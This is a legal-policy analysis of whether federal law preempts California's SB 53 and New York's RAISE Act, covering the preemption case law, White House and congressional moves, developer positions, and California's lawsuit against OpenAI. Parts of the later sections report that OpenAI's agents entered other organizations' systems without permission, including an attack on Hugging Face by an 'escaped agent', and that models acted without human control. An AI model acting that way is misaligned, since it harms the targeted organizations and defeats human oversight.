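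California would answer by citing *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr sued the manufacturer of her failed pacemaker under Florida law. A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that were "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that Florida could still award damages for breaking a state duty that matched a federal requirement. The damages gave the company another reason to obey the federal requirement without adding a new one.

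The two lines of cases can be reconciled. Florida was enforcing a duty of care that predated any federal device law, and Congress had left the states some room to regulate in that area. Arizona was punishing breaches of a federal registration scheme in a field that Congress had occupied, which left the states no room to regulate. The Court acknowledged in *Arizona* that a state may sometimes make a violation of federal law a crime, but not in an occupied field.

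California's clause has something in common with each. The state has its own duty to report incidents, as Florida had its own duty of care, and the developer, unlike the immigrants in Arizona, chose to follow the federal standard. But in the example the company has not broken the state's own duty, so the penalty rests wholly on the federal one. The attorney general would have a stronger case against a company that reported after 30 days or never reported, because it would have missed both deadlines. The state could also argue that its own duty applied again once the company stopped qualifying for the substitute.

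The result would depend on what Congress or the agency had done. If the designated document were only guidance, the clause would probably survive, because guidance doesn't have the force of law and California would have no federal enforcement scheme to interfere with. If it were a binding regulation with its own penalties, the company would have a serious argument under *Buckman*, and under *Arizona* too if the regulation occupied the field. The clause is therefore weakest when a full federal reporting system makes the state's own unnecessary, which is presumably the situation its drafters hoped for.

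A state office could reduce the risk by designating a binding rule only if the federal statute or agency allowed state enforcement. Congress often allows it, for example by letting state attorneys general sue under federal consumer laws. If a court struck down the penalty, California's severability clause should keep the rest of the reporting rules in force, though companies could then use the federal route without risking a state penalty.

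### What lawyers have argued about these two laws

Few lawyers have argued in any detail that federal power over national security alone displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Frazier comes closest, though he didn't discuss the text of either law. He would let states "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts" and police unfair practices. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws, so he might object to less of them than his phrase "squarely and exclusively" suggests. He would presumably still object to any duty that applies before a model is in use.

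The federal government's lawyers have mostly relied on other theories. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws is framed as a response to national-security threats, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, the order instructs the Justice Department to sue and suggests as grounds the Commerce Clause, conflict with existing federal regulations, and anything else the department can find. In July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly displaces state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. That argument does not claim that the whole field is federal. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged Colorado's act in court, but the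 state rewrote it before any judge ruled. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year mentions no suit against California's or New York's frontier law.

Private lawyers have doubted these theories from the start. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) concluded that the order's initiatives were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption and advised companies to keep complying with state laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) expected the administration's theories to face significant obstacles in court. Both firms advise businesses that would benefit from preemption, which makes their doubts more persuasive. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares the state laws with Chinese emergency planning, states that SB 53 and the RAISE Act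 "generally cannot be preempted without an act of Congress".

Bullock accepts much of the national-security premise. He argues that serious regulation of frontier AI will almost certainly have to be federal, because Washington has far more expertise and is "constitutionally and practically speaking" the only government that can be trusted with complex national-security projects. He also suspects that constitutional limits might stop New York's financial regulator from supervising California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. But he calls the three state laws an important foundation, and he opposed the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act because, as written, it would have displaced too many state laws.

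Bullock supports replacing the states' frontier laws with equally strong federal ones, which he calls a very reasonable compromise. But he thought a court would probably read the draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development as covering more than the three frontier acts. On his account, the states are regulating where Congress has not, and Congress can displace their laws by passing its own.

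## Whether federal officials and developers accept deference in place of preemption

No current federal law clearly displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so people who want only the federal government to regulate catastrophic AI risk can either persuade Congress to override the state laws or settle for state laws that defer to federal rules. The Trump administration has sought an override from Congress since Newsom signed SB 53 and has shown little interest in deference. Among developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted state frontier laws at least until Congress acts, while others in the industry have fought state regulation in court and in elections.

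### The administration's campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, including any that make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. (Companies sometimes argue that requiring them to publish something is compelled speech.) States with onerous laws could lose some of their share of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

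A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 called SB 53 burdensome and described its concern with catastrophic risk as speculative. Trump left that passage out of the order he signed, which criticized only one state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination.

The leaked criticism is hard to reconcile with the exclusive-competence objection. An official who thinks catastrophic AI risk is speculative has a reason to oppose any regulation of it, whereas the objection is that the risk is so serious that only the federal government should deal with it. The administration has since moved closer to the second view, most visibly in the voluntary accord Trump signed with six companies in September 2026, but its position on state laws has not changed.

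In the order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Cal OES might be able to defer to such a standard by designating it under the federal-equivalence route, but Trump wanted one that would override state laws whether or not the states considered it adequate. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the commission's efforts.

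The Justice Department has challenged Colorado's act in court, but it is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. This doesn't show that the department is satisfied with the deference clauses, because it may have thought the case too weak, as several law firms did. The clauses may themselves have weakened the case by removing the easiest argument, that a company cannot obey both governments. New York's act also has not taken effect, though plaintiffs often challenge a law before it does.

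In its March 2026 framework, the White House went beyond deference and asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. It recommended that states keep their power to enforce general laws, including fraud and consumer protection laws, and to decide how their own agencies use AI. It also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards.

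But the White House proposed no federal equivalent of the requirements states would lose, so a state that accepted the recommendation would be deferring to a decision not to regulate.

### The Super Intelligence Task Force

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, based on a memorandum of 13 October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. According to the National Law Review, the new task force absorbs the litigation task force, which then-Attorney General Pam Bondi announced in January, and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits about advanced AI.

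The new task force has a much broader role than the old one. It organizes criminal and civil enforcement, sets priorities and advises on legislation. Its stated targets are foreign governments, international criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

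The body created only to sue states now sits inside one mainly concerned with misuse, which could mean that suing states has become a lower priority. It could equally mean that future suits against states will have the support of national-security lawyers, who are better placed to argue that a state law interferes with federal work. The memorandum commits the task force to promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation", which is close to the language of the December order. The published account of the memorandum doesn't mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

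The department now has staff who could help state officials understand the threats behind the incidents reported to them. Cal OES could usefully send them a report of an AI-assisted attack by a foreign government, for example. However, the six functions listed in the memorandum include coordinating with other federal agencies but not with states.

### From a ten-year ban to a three-year trade

Congress has come closer than the White House to offering something in return for state authority, though its first serious attempt at preemption included no federal rules for frontier developers. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote to remove it, and the Senate did so by 99 to 1.

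On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft with four other members from both parties. The 269-page draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but let them regulate how people use and deploy models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

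In exchange, large frontier developers would have to meet federal requirements that resemble the states'. The draft uses the states' revenue threshold, and its definition of catastrophic risk uses their casualty and damage thresholds and covers much the same conduct. Developers would have to publish frontier AI frameworks and, before releasing a model, disclose which risks they assessed, what they found and how they responded.

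In some respects the draft is tougher than any of the three state laws. Licensed independent auditors would check each large developer every six months, twice as often as in Illinois, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that left a violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation under SB 53. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and $300 million over three years.

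The sponsors therefore accepted much of what California and New York had enacted, but they wanted it in federal law. A document from Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" because the federal government could implement them better. Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. The same document from Trahan's office said the draft would also preempt AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which concerns labeling AI-generated content.

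| Question | Federal-equivalence route in California and New York | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the federal rule is good enough? | The state office | Congress |
| What state law gives way? | The duty to report incidents | Any state law specifically regulating AI development |
| Can a state add stricter duties afterward? | Yes | Not on development, for three years |
| Can state attorneys general enforce the federal standard? | Yes, against developers that choose it | Yes |
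| What happens if the federal rule ends? | The state must revoke its designation, and its own rule applies again | The bar expires with the main federal requirements |

The draft has one advantage for the states, shown in the enforcement row. Congress would authorize their attorneys general to enforce the federal standards, which would remove most of the doubt about whether a state may penalize a breach of a federal rule.

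The federal bar on state laws would expire after three years, along with the federal audits and disclosure requirements. A preempted state law normally stays on the books, so SB 53 would then become enforceable again unless California had repealed it or Congress had extended the bar. If Congress did nothing, developers would again be subject to the state laws of 2026, which would be a poor result for a company that wanted permanent relief but tolerable for California.

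If the draft did not bar state laws, and its incident-reporting rules matched New York's 72-hour deadline and 24-hour emergency notice, all three states could consider designating those rules. Illinois might accept the federal rules in place of its whole act, since the draft includes the audits Illinois requires. Developers would still have to produce frameworks and transparency reports for California and New York, but they already write those once for several states. The bar on state laws would therefore save them little paperwork under the existing frontier laws. Its main value to them would be protection that a deference clause in SB 53 cannot offer, from future state laws and from laws on other subjects such as AB 2013.

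Safety groups objected most to that part. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify preemption.

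The draft never became law. On frontier safety, each proposal since 2025, including the FRONTIER Act in July and Trahan's later proposal to spare stricter state laws, has taken less authority from the states than the one before. The 99-to-1 vote and opposition from Democrats probably contributed more to this shift than the deference clauses did.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Members will then be deciding whether to displace two state laws that are already in force.

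### What developers have asked for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but AI was advancing too quickly to wait for agreement in Washington.

OpenAI has taken a similar position since then, though its August 2025 letter to Newsom had asked for much broader deference. In February 2026, the month Lehane praised the two states' approach, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It defended its conduct under the state's rules rather than questioning the state's right to regulate the model.

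OpenAI's later request for a stronger California law and its single framework for all three states are good evidence that it can accept state frontier laws that resemble one another. They are weaker evidence that it accepts state authority permanently, because Lehane's proposal would still put the federal government in charge of the most powerful systems. What OpenAI calls harmonization would lead to nearly the same result as what the White House wants from Congress. The two proposals differ mainly on what should happen until Congress acts.

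A company that supports aligning state and federal rules will help a state write a law that federal rules can later replace, but a company that wants states out of the field has no reason to help. It also has some reason to resist, since a moderate state law weakens the argument that Congress must step in.

Musk's company xAI sued at the end of 2025, asking a federal court in California to permanently stop Attorney General Bonta from enforcing AB 2013 against it, according to the National Law Review. In its complaint, xAI emphasizes how much it spent on finding good training data and keeping that information from competitors. It did not challenge SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013.

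xAI may have had several reasons for that choice, but the texts of the two laws suggest one. AB 2013 contains no right to redact trade secrets, and SB 53 does. If that explains the choice, redaction has protected SB 53 from at least one lawsuit, though on commercial grounds and not because of national security.

Other opponents have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million, favors a single national framework for AI. Its main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 the committee chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his support doesn't establish OpenAI's position, but it suggests that some of the company's leaders may not agree with Lehane's praise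 for state laws.

Trade groups are the most consistent supporters of preemption. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed SB 53 even after lawmakers added the exclusion for federal activity, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, has argued for a single set of national rules. These groups represent many companies that will never train a frontier model. Because those companies don't have to write a framework, the right to redact one doesn't help them, but a broad ban on state AI laws would help them considerably.

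### How state officials have replied

Bores told reporters that when the committee announced it would spend millions against him for trying to regulate large technology companies, he simply forwarded the message to his constituents.

Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the law should have done more. He calls its failure to cover the attack on Hugging Face a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom's administration expressed a similar view in its November recommendations.

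State attorneys general have defended their authority on principle. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser threatened to sue over the December 2025 order. California Attorney General Bonta, whose office defended SB 53 in 2025 as an ordinary state safety law, has treated that law as one tool among several. When he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, his office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

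The administration wants states to stop regulating AI development, while California is preparing to regulate more of it. The proposed 48-hour deadline would also reduce the deference California offers, just when Congress is most likely to create federal rules it could defer to.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the second lets the state act against something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither the caption nor the opening account of the case mentions SB 53.

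The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its first claim, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, that claim alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state doesn't need SB 53 to make this claim, because fraud and unauthorized access were illegal long before frontier AI laws existed.

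Bonta had good reasons not to rely on SB 53. Cal OES had already said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, so a state lawyer suing under SB 53 would have to explain why the agency was wrong. The general laws require no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 would cover that only if the policies were part of the company's published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards it didn't maintain.

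Each violation carries a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, so 400 violations would equal one maximum SB 53 fine. Courts decide how to count violations, and the total can be very large when a company has misled many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

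OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office to advance safety standards for the whole industry. He did not argue that the subject was a federal matter, though the company's lawyers may still do so in court.

### Why the deference clauses don't reach the lawsuit

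The clauses that defer to federal authority apply only to duties under SB 53. Section 5(c) adds that these duties are in addition to those under other laws. A developer that qualified for every exemption in SB 53 could still be sued for fraud or public nuisance.

Redaction offers no protection in a state investigation either. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company that wants to withhold a trade secret or a dangerous technical detail generally has to justify it to the attorney general or a judge. Courts can order the parties to keep documents confidential, but the attorney general could still see far more than Cal OES receives in an incident report.

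Anyone who believes that only the federal government can weigh the risks and benefits of AI testing should be more troubled by the nuisance claim than by SB 53, which only holds developers to safeguards they chose themselves. To decide the claim, a San Francisco judge would have to weigh the harm from OpenAI's testing against its social value, and could then order the company to test its models differently. Some of that testing measures hacking ability, which federal security agencies also want to understand.

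OpenAI could argue that the legislature has already settled what frontier developers must do and that a judge should not add to it. The California Supreme Court recognized a limit of this kind in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), holding that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But the court also said that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. Although SB 53 doesn't require a report of every attack by an escaped agent, it doesn't permit those attacks. The cumulative-duties clause further weakens OpenAI's argument.

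Private groups can use the same general law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated a few days before the state's suit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed preemption in June. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have investigated thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted without human control.

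Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff can seek an injunction if it has lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organization may meet this test when it diverts staff time and resources to deal with a company's conduct. If these groups win, one court order could bind five leading developers without any of the allowances Wiener wrote into SB 53.

Most of the federal proposals would not prevent such suits. The White House framework would leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection against AI developers. The framework would stop states from punishing a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model, but OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The June draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, but the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in California.

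A developer could reply that a court order about how to test models regulates development, regardless of which law the order is based on. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the airline advertising case, where Congress had used the broader words "relating to". The developer would probably lose under a statute that uses the word "specifically". Preemption on the terms Congress has considered so far would therefore displace the state laws that defer to federal authority and leave general state laws without such provisions in place.
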